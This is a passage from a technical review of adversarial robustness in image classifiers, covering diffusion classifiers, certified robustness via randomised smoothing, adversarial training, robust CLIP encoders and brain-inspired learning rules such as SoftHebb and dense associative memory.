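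They also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can be easy to fool. In their example, nearly all points of class 0 lie in a thin shell around a ball in high-dimensional space, and a tiny fraction lie inside the ball. Class 1 lies mostly far away, with an even tinier fraction inside the ball. The model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has only about $10^{-127}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1, so the model gives class 0 almost no probability inside the ball and assigns that region to class 1.

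An attacker can move almost any class 0 point inwards by at most 0.1 and change the prediction. The move also raises the likelihood, so the detector accepts the point. Yet the model differs from the true distribution only where data almost never occur, and standard measures of the difference between the two can be arbitrarily small. The example depends on an unusual arrangement of the data, but it rules out any general guarantee based on a good likelihood alone.

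### Diffusion classifiers under attack

Diffusion models model photographs much better than the generative models in these early studies did. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a diffusion classifier against AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also built a stronger version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the image in five small steps to make it more likely under the diffusion model, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. This adjustment ignores the class and is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation. To save time, a modified network predicts the noise for all ten classes at once.

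| Classifier | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier generative classifiers | 92.9–95.9% | 0–8.2% | 0–26.4% | 0.01–15.78 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |
| Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
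| Adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 0.01 |

The plain diffusion classifier is the more informative case, because AutoAttack can compute its gradients directly. Its robust accuracy of 35.94% at the full 8/255 is far below what adversarial training achieves, but high for a model that never trained on adversarial examples. The diffusion encoder with a linear probe in the previous section kept only 3.41% at half that budget.

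Chen and colleagues also trained the modified network with cross-entropy on the labels instead of the denoising loss. Its clean accuracy was 82.48% and its robust accuracy was 0%. This comparison comes close to the evidence needed for premise 2, because the design and labelled images stayed the same and only the objective changed. The researchers hypothesise that a network has to find robust features to remove noise, but not to predict labels.

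The higher figure of 75.67% deserves more caution because it comes from an approximate attack. An exact attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier has to compute gradients through its five preparatory steps, which took too much memory, so the main attack treated those steps as if they left the image unchanged. With only one preparatory step, the exact attack was feasible and gave nearly the same result as the approximate one (69.53% and 69.92%, respectively). This is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't cover the full five-step system.

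Other results are harder to interpret. The preparatory steps give an ordinary classifier 71.68% robust accuracy if each step uses one random noise level, but only 2.34% if each step averages over all levels. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness smooths the classifier rather than merely hindering the attack. An attack that slightly bends the image, instead of changing pixel values within a norm, left the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy unchanged at 93.55%, which may mean that the attack did not work properly.

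The lead over adversarial training was 4.8 points, and the margin of error with 512 images is also about 4 points either way. On nine broad ImageNet classes at 4/255, the lead was only 1.8 points, measured on 256 images.

Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence, and their test of a rival method, DiffPure, shows how much this can matter. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean images before an ordinary classifier labels them. Its creators had reported 71.29% robust accuracy at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues reduced that to 44.53% with exact gradients and better settings.

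The paper supports its results with a theorem about an ideal diffusion model, and reports that this model has 100% robust accuracy. But the ideal model fits both the training and test images, so the result is weak evidence of robustness on new images. An attacked image is nearly always closest to its own original, so the model can classify it by matching it to that original.

### Certified robustness

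A proof that no small perturbation can change a prediction avoids the problem of weak attacks. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides such proofs for $\ell_2$ perturbations. A diffusion classifier averages over random noise. If the noise is large compared with the perturbation, noisy copies of the original and altered images are nearly indistinguishable, so the averages cannot differ much. This limits how fast the classifier's output can change, but the direct proof gives only a weak guarantee. The certified radius can never exceed 0.39, and in practice it averaged 0.156.

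For a stronger guarantee, they turned to randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image thousands of times, classifies every copy and takes the most common answer. If this class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class gets at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

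where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

Smoothing needs a classifier that is accurate on very noisy images, and ordinary networks are not unless they are trained on such images. Chen and colleagues extended the diffusion classifier to estimate how likely a noisy image is under each class. The next table compares its certified accuracy with that of DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method classifies correctly, with a proof that no change to the image within the given radius would alter the prediction.

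| $\ell_2$ radius | CIFAR-10, diffusion classifier | CIFAR-10, DensePure | ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, diffusion classifier | ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, DensePure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% | 46.3% | 35.4% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% | 35.2% | 26.0% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% | 18.6% |

Both methods use diffusion models, so the difference suggests that classifying by likelihood helps beyond removing noise. On CIFAR-10 the advantage is small at larger radii, where some smoothed ordinary networks do about as well. One reached 52.4% at a radius of 0.75, and another 38.0% at 1.0. The diffusion classifier was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues could run it on only 10,000 noisy copies of each image, a tenth of the usual number, and fewer copies give smaller proven radii.

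No future attack can lower these figures, but they cover only fairly small perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation only up to about 2.3/255. Covering all those up to 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. The proofs apply only to the smoothed classifier, so they don't confirm the 75.67% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

The main obstacle to using these classifiers is the amount of computation they need. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, certifying one small image takes about 100 million network evaluations, although the figure in the paper is a billion. Using the same noise for every class lets the classifier use as few as eight noise levels without losing accuracy. For ImageNet, the researchers also discard unlikely classes early, and together these measures reduce the computation by a factor of 1,000.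 Even without certification, the fastest version of the Robust Diffusion Classifier takes 1.43 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network.

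## Encoders trained to resist perturbations

Adversarial training attacks the network at every step and trains it on the attacked images, whereas the diffusion classifiers of the previous section became partly robust without training on attacks. The networks with the highest robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks rely on adversarial training. Most of them learn end to end from labels, which is a problem for premise 2. But they are also the best evidence for premise 3, that training can yield features that are both predictive and stable. A version of the method also works without labels.

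### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, one training step goes like this:

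1. Take a batch of labelled images and give each a random perturbation of at most 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss, pulling each image back whenever it leaves the budget.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images.

The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With the attack included, a training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

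The earlier example with a wide and a narrow input shows how this changes the features. The class means are ±1 for the wide input and ±0.1 for the narrow one. Suppose both start with a weight of 1, and the attacker can move each input by 0.2. A positive example at its class mean has a lead of 1.1. The worst perturbation moves the inputs from 1 and 0.1 to 0.8 and −0.1, which cuts the lead to 0.7. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step adds each input's value, times $1/(1+e^{m})$ for a lead of $m$, to its weight:

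| | Weight of wide input | Weight of narrow input |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After an ordinary step | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| After an adversarial step | 1.27 | 0.97 |

The ordinary step increases the weight on the narrow input, while the adversarial step, using the same labels, reduces it because the attack makes that input point to the wrong class. Further adversarial steps push the weight towards zero, where the attacker gains nothing by changing the input.

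Bartoldson and colleagues use the TRADES version of the objective, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for the largest change an attacker can cause in the network's prediction. The penalty needs no label because it compares two outputs of the same network.

### The accuracy to beat

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the most robust network on each track of the RobustBench leaderboard, measured with AutoAttack:

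| Benchmark | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a network's features sparser after training. The first has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which scored 73.71%.

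The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and its ImageNet figure is out of date. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a giant vision transformer trained on a web-scale image collection beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points for $\ell_\infty$ and 14.2 points for $\ell_2$. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported 71.54% under AutoAttack. An alternative method therefore has to beat an accuracy closer to 72% than to 62% on ImageNet at the usual budget of 4/255.

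None of the encoders trained without attacks comes near these figures. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% on CIFAR-10 would match the leaderboard, but it was measured on 512 images with an approximate attack.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's networks with ordinary networks of exactly the same design where published figures existed. The robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The two groups also differ in training recipe, so the gaps are not due only to robustness. Network design also affects robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that changing little more than the first layers, which cut the image into patches, had a significant effect.

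### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Would more computation close the remaining gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generative models of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the loss is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

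where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%.

The formula was useful at practical scales. It implied that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data, and a network with less than a third as many parameters then did about 1 point better with the same training compute. The ceiling is a much longer extrapolation. All of Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments together used a little over $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

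To find out what might cause a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images. The people were right on about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

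Some of the attacked images no longer showed their labelled class. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, an attack had changed a horse so that people also took it for another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

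The human comparison relied on only three colleagues looking at tiny pictures. They also misclassified some of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The close match between the two figures of 90% may be partly luck. Even so, the invalid images are strong evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR-10 images show, so no method should be expected to score 100%. A gap of 17 points between the network and people remains even on the valid images.

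### What robust features look like

Perturbations that fool a robust network can fool people too, which suggests that the two use some of the same features. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) examined those features directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, which is enough to change every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by about 2/255.

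| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, $\ell_2$ budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Their main test uses the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild CIFAR-10. It alters a photograph $x_1$ until its representation matches that of an unrelated photograph $x_2$. The result looks like $x_2$ when the network is robust, but usually still looks like $x_1$ when the network is standard, even though the standard network represents it almost exactly as it does $x_2$. The robust network's reconstructions also resembled their targets for kinds of object absent from its training data, and for kaleidoscope patterns.

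When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far $x_1$ could move, they could bring a standard network's representation close to the target with a small change. For the robust network, they needed a change much larger than the training budget of 3.

They also altered images to maximise a single entry of the representation. In a standard network this mostly produced abstract patterns. In a robust network, maximising an entry produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from any starting image. By stopping early, they could add stripes to a photograph without destroying the rest of it. When they moved gradually from one image's representation to another's, the reconstructed images changed plausibly instead of showing two overlaid pictures.

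Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robust features are closer to human perception. Most of the evidence is pictures that the reader has to judge by eye. A pattern that looks like stripes to a person may not lead the network to the categories a person would choose.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that last point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them confidently classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They searched by adjusting the input of an image generator, so the resulting images had recognisable content. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images.

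On images built to make it disagree with another network, each classifier matched the participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' low scores are weaker evidence against them than they appear. When two classifiers disagree and a person has to pick one of their answers, exactly one classifier agrees with the person, so the four scores had to average about 50%. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

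A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among participants. Robust networks therefore share a good deal with human vision, but their category boundaries still differ from ours in places that a search can find.

### Guessed labels

Adversarial training needs many more images than ordinary training, and labelling them is expensive. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and Alayrac and colleagues separately proposed using a network's predictions as labels. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then train a new network adversarially on both sets.

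The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows why this can work. There, one labelled example is enough for a classifier with 99% accuracy, but a robust classifier needs many examples to average out the noise in its weights. Suppose the first classifier guesses labels for $N$ new points, and we multiply each point by its guessed label and average the results. One guess in a hundred is wrong, so the signal in each weight shrinks from 1 to about

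$$0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$$

while the noise still falls to about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, much as it would with correct labels. Robustness in this model takes many images but hardly any labels.

Generated images can serve the same purpose as unlabelled photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network only on generated images, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the previous record.

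These methods reduce the need for human labels, but they still train the network to predict a class. Their success is therefore little evidence for or against training on class labels.

### Attacks on the representation

Contrastive adversarial training removes classes from the objective altogether. The first such method, RoCL, from Kim and colleagues in 2020, makes the contrastive loss itself the target of the attack:

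$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\text{con}}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x^+)\right)\right]$$

The attacker perturbs one copy of a photograph so that the encoder no longer matches it with the other copy $x^+$ and confuses it with a different photograph. The encoder then learns to match the two copies despite the perturbation. ACL, from Jiang and colleagues, combines two contrastive losses that differ in which pairs they match. DeACL first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder, then trains a second encoder to reproduce the first one's representations even under attack.

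*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* compares contrastive encoders trained this way with encoders adversarially trained with labels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A final round of adversarial training of the whole network on labels improved the contrastive encoders a lot, giving them better clean and robust accuracy than networks trained with labels from the start. Encoders already trained with labels gained little from the extra round.

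Both labels and an initial stage of learning without them helped here, and neither result fits the idea that labels spoil the features. The same study compared how each network represented clean and attacked images. The two representations differed sharply in ordinary networks but were very similar after adversarial training, with or without labels. Adversarial training seems to matter far more for stability than whether the training uses labels.

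Another option is to keep the labels and add a self-supervised task. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and also had them predict how far an image had been rotated. The table gives accuracy under PGD, which is probably somewhat higher than accuracy under AutoAttack would be.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
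|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on labels | 85.46% | 66.98% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| Same, plus rotation task on unaltered images | 86.59% | 68.71% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
| Same, plus rotation task, attacks on both tasks | 84.61% | 68.61% | 48.11% | 38.76% |

Learning to predict rotations on unattacked images improved accuracy on clean and weakly attacked images, but not on images attacked at the full budget. Attacking the rotated images during training, but only to disrupt category prediction, raised accuracy at the full budget by about 1 point. The gain was larger, 3.4 points, when the training attacks also targeted rotation prediction. A jigsaw puzzle task worked about as well as rotation, so the benefit probably comes from the more varied attacks and not from anything specific to rotation.

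### Fine-tuning CLIP without labels

Training a large encoder adversarially from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some researchers start from an existing one. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, is a popular choice because many other systems build on it. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several methods for making CLIP robust, including *Robust CLIP*, the related Sim-CLIP, and one that also covers CLIP's text encoder.

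*Robust CLIP* fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ of the original image encoder $\phi_0$ so that attacked images keep their original representation:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

This needs images but no labels or captions. It also anchors the new encoder to the old one, so systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. The anchor prevents collapse, since a collapsed encoder's outputs would be far from those of $\phi_0$ on most images.

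If training keeps the distance below $r$ for every allowed perturbation, including no perturbation, then $\phi(x+\delta)$ and $\phi(x)$ both lie within $r$ of the same point, so they are at most $2r$ apart. However, $\phi$ has to approximate features of $\phi_0$ that may be brittle. It cannot reproduce brittle features exactly and also keep them stable under perturbation, so it loses some of the information that the original encoder used.

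### From a stable encoder to a stable classifier

Premise 4 is that a classifier built on stable features is itself stable. Suppose no allowed perturbation moves the representation by more than $\kappa$ in $\ell_2$ distance, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the linear head's weights for the predicted class and a rival. By the bound from the first section, the prediction cannot change if, for every rival $b$,

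$$\text{lead over } b > \kappa\,\|w_a-w_b\|_2$$

Take a picture of a cat and an encoder with $\kappa = 0.5$:

| Rival | Lead of "cat" | $\|w_a-w_b\|_2$ | Largest possible change | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Fox | 2.5 | 6 | 3.0 | No |

The fox has the lower score, but the prediction can change to fox more easily because the fox's weights differ more from the cat's. With CLIP, the weight vectors are the representations of captions such as "a photo of a cat". If two of these vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.75, they are $\sqrt{2-1.5} \approx 0.71$ apart. A lead of 0.05 is then safe only if $\kappa$ is below 0.07.

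A small $\kappa$ is informative only if the size of the head's weights is also known. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, point out that an encoder can lower a penalty on the $\ell_2$ shift by shrinking its whole representation. Larger weights in the head then compensate for the shrinkage, so the penalty falls but the robustness stays the same.

Their remedy is to let the encoder output a Gaussian distribution, $p(z \mid x)$, instead of a single vector, and to measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and attacked distributions. If the spread $\sigma$ is the same for both, the divergence is the squared shift divided by $2\sigma^2$. Shrinking everything leaves it unchanged. They prove that, for any later task and any head whose loss never exceeds $M$,

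$$\text{attacked loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x+\delta)\right)\right]}$$

With $M = 3$, a worst-case shift of a fifth of $\sigma$ on every image gives a divergence of 0.02 and adds at most 0.3 to the loss. A shift of $\sigma$ could add up to 1.5. The last term contains no labels, so training can make it small before anyone knows what the encoder will be used for. But training can only estimate the worst shift by attacking the encoder, and the bound limits only the average loss, so the loss on individual images may still be large.

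Premise 4 is thus true once we add the condition on the head. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, which compares contrastive methods, also tests ordinary heads on frozen, adversarially trained encoders. For encoders whose contrastive loss had used labels, this gave nearly the same robustness as adversarially training the whole network. Robustness can therefore survive a new head, at least when the encoder and head are trained on the same dataset, which is easier than moving to a new task.

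Fine-tuning is riskier because it changes $\kappa$ itself. If the loss is computed only on clean images, the encoder can learn brittle features again. In Gilmer and colleagues' two-sphere task, further training made even a perfect solution fragile.

A public encoder's vulnerability, by contrast, can survive fine-tuning. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, describe attacks that someone can prepare on such an encoder without knowing the later task. These attacks still work after a user has fine-tuned the encoder on private data. An earlier defence, Gen-AF, fine-tunes the encoder adversarially for each task. In one example from the paper, Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

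Their own method, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third trained only on the user's clean data, and weights their predictions by confidence. Across encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 by eleven methods, average clean accuracy stayed at about 93% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 79.18% to 94.51% on traffic signs.

Much of that rise probably comes from training an extra encoder on the traffic signs, which has little to do with robustness. The threat is also fairly mild, since the attacker knows the public encoder but not the finished system. An attacker who knew all three encoders could look for an image on which the unprotected encoder is confidently wrong. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences with adaptive attacks of this sort, so readers should not take the title's "zero-sacrifice" as a claim about white-box robustness.

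### Attacks left out of training

A common objection to adversarial training is that it teaches the network to resist the perturbations the trainer chose but leaves the underlying cause of its fragility in place, so other attacks can still exploit it.

Networks are less resistant to attacks that differ from those used in training. One network that Kucer and colleagues trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 had 64.46% accuracy under PGD at that budget, 34.05% at 1.0 and 8.13% at 2.0. Changing the norm also lowers accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks scored 84.77% under those attacks but 53.32% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255.

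But 53.32% is still a lot, when an ordinary network scores about zero. Transfer in the other direction was better. The network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did almost as well under $\ell_2$ attacks at 0.5, although an $\ell_2$ attacker can change 16 colour values by 32/255 each, four times what the network had met in training. The reconstructions by Engstrom and colleagues also changed character far outside the training budget. None of this should have happened if the network had only learned to ignore one list of perturbations. Adversarial training apparently changes which features a network uses, as the example with the narrow input suggests, but it removes only those that the chosen attacks can reverse.

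The trainer could probably add attacks that use other small perturbations, though this would take more computation and somewhat reduce clean accuracy. For larger changes, the labels become unreliable, because the method assumes that an attacked image still belongs to its original class, and that is safe only for small budgets. On CIFAR-10 the assumption already fails for some images at 8/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training create such mislabelled images too. A network trained at a much larger budget would often learn to call a picture a horse after the attack had turned it into something else. To correct the labels, someone would have to look at the attacked images and relabel them at every step of training.

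## Learning rules and training targets taken from brains and human judgement

People recognise slightly altered photographs without adversarial training, so some researchers have looked to the brain for an alternative. They copy how neurons might learn, how the early visual system processes an image, or which images evoke similar responses to one another in people or monkeys. Researchers can combine these approaches with standard methods, for example by training a network on class labels with a brain-like learning rule.

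### Learning from local information

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, starts with the error at the output and passes it back through every layer. Changing a weight in an early layer therefore requires information about all the later layers. A local learning rule uses only information available at the connection itself, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins.

The oldest local rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. It needs no labels, which suits Hinton's argument that labels carry too little information to set most of the weights. In its simplest form, the rule adds $\eta\, x\, y$ to a weight, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the neuron's output and $\eta$ the learning rate. As *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the weights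 then grow without limit. Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, prevent this with a second term:

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik})$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $k$, and $u_k$ is the neuron's weighted sum of its inputs. The output $y_k$ is the neuron's share of the layer's total activity, so neurons compete, and those that best match the image learn the most from it.

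Suppose a neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8) and receives the input (1, 0). Its weighted sum is 0.6. With $y_k = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the new weights are about (0.66, 0.76). The weight vector has turned towards the input, and its length is still almost exactly 1. The simple rule would give (0.69, 0.80), which has a length of 1.06, and the length would keep growing with every image.

After many images, each neuron's weights approach the average of a cluster of similar images. This resembles the rule that picks the nearest cluster centre. In the earlier theory of feature averaging, that rule withstood much larger perturbations than the averaging network did.

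Moraitis and colleagues trained one layer of 2,000 SoftHebb neurons on MNIST without labels, then trained a linear head on labels. Its clean accuracy was 97.80%, compared with 98.65% for a network of the same size trained end to end. Under PGD attacks, the end-to-end network's accuracy dropped to about 50% at a budget of 16/255. The SoftHebb network's accuracy didn't drop to that level until the budget reached about 64/255, at which the end-to-end network scored zero. Many of the successful attacks on SoftHebb had visibly turned one digit into another.

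Two control experiments show that neither competition between neurons nor the absence of labels explains SoftHebb's robustness on its own. A network trained by backpropagation with the same kind of competition was still less robust than SoftHebb. K-means clustering and principal component analysis, two standard methods that also learn without labels, gave less robust features than SoftHebb when all three used 100 units.

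The result may not extend to harder images. On CIFAR-10, SoftHebb reached only 50.27% clean accuracy in a preliminary test. Even on MNIST, the perturbation budget of 64/255 (about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) is a little below the 0.3 that researchers commonly use for adversarially trained networks.

### Predictive coding and the forward-forward algorithm

In predictive coding, each layer computes a prediction of a neighbouring layer's activity, and separate units hold the difference between the predicted and actual activity. During training on labels, the program fixes the input and the correct output. It then adjusts the activities of the layers between them in many small steps until the differences are as small as possible. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity at one end of its connection and the remaining difference at the other.

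Predictive coding can produce nearly the same network as backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) compares the two methods on image networks of identical design. Their accuracy was practically the same, and the predictive-coding updates stayed close to the true gradient throughout training, but predictive coding needed about 100 times as much computation. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) adds that the trained network can classify in a single forward pass, like an ordinary network. If the updates are nearly the same, we should expect the features to be about as brittle too, so making the learning rule local is not enough to make them robust.

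Other researchers use predictive coding when classifying an image rather than during training. *Predify* (2021) adds feedback connections to existing deep networks, so that each layer's activity changes over several steps to fit the predictions better. On average, the networks became more resistant to targeted attacks with each step, but they remained far less resistant than the best defences. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) uses a separate predictive-coding network to clean attacked MNIST images before an ordinary network classifies them. The attacks target only the ordinary network. An attack that also computed gradients through the cleaning step might do much better, as this kind of attack did against DiffPure.

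Hinton's forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer has its own objective, which is to respond strongly to "positive" examples and weakly to "negative" ones (*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025). The strength of a layer's response is called its goodness. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains how to make the examples for MNIST by overwriting the first few pixels of a digit with a code for a label. The label is correct in positive examples and wrong in negative ones. To classify a new digit, the program tries each of the ten codes, adds up the goodness of the layers for each code, and picks the label with the highest total.

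The original algorithm thus removes the error signal from the output but keeps the labels. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes it as, in effect, fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each. Every layer learns whatever helps to tell correct labels from wrong ones, and a faint texture can be as useful for this as a shape.

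An attacker can still use backpropagation against a locally trained network, because anyone who knows the finished weights can compute the gradient with respect to the image, however the network learned them. The exception is a network containing parts with no known derivative. The forward-forward algorithm can train such networks too, but gradient masking could easily make them seem more robust than they are.

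### Dense associative memory

An associative memory stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a damaged copy. The standard model is the Hopfield network, in which every neuron has the value +1 or −1. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, generalised it by changing its energy, a number that is low when the network's state matches a stored pattern. For a state $\sigma$ and stored memories $\xi^1$ to $\xi^K$, the energy is

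$$E(\sigma) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} F\left(\sum_i \xi_i^\mu \sigma_i\right), \qquad F(x) = x^n$$

The network flips one neuron at a time whenever this lowers the energy. The original Hopfield network uses the power $n = 2$. Higher powers make the energy drop more steeply around each memory, so more memories fit without interfering. Krotov and Hopfield's formula for large networks implies that 784 neurons can store about 59 random patterns without errors at $n = 2$ and about 15,000 at $n = 3$.

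To classify a digit, the classifier holds 784 neurons at the values of the image's pixels and updates ten others, one for each label, once. In this version, $F$ is zero for negative inputs. The classifier is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, whose units are ordinary ReLUs when $n=2$. Its 2,000 memories are learned from the labels by backpropagation, rather than copied from training images.

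The power $n$ determines how the memories share the work. Suppose one memory matches the image with a strength of 0.9, and a hundred others match it with a strength of 0.3 each:

| Power | Contribution of the best match | Total of the hundred weak matches |
|---|---|---|
| $n=2$ | 0.81 | 9 |
| $n=30$ | 0.04 | 0.00000000000002 |

When the power $n$ is 2, the weak matches together outweigh the best one, so a memory can be a fragment that several digits share. At $n=30$, the best match almost entirely determines the classification, so that memory has to contain nearly everything about the digit. In Krotov and Hopfield's trained networks, the memories did not look like digits at $n=2$ and $n=3$, but at high powers most were prototypes, or blurred versions of whole digits. A prototype-based classifier should be harder to attack, because the attacker can no longer add up tiny effects over many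 memories.

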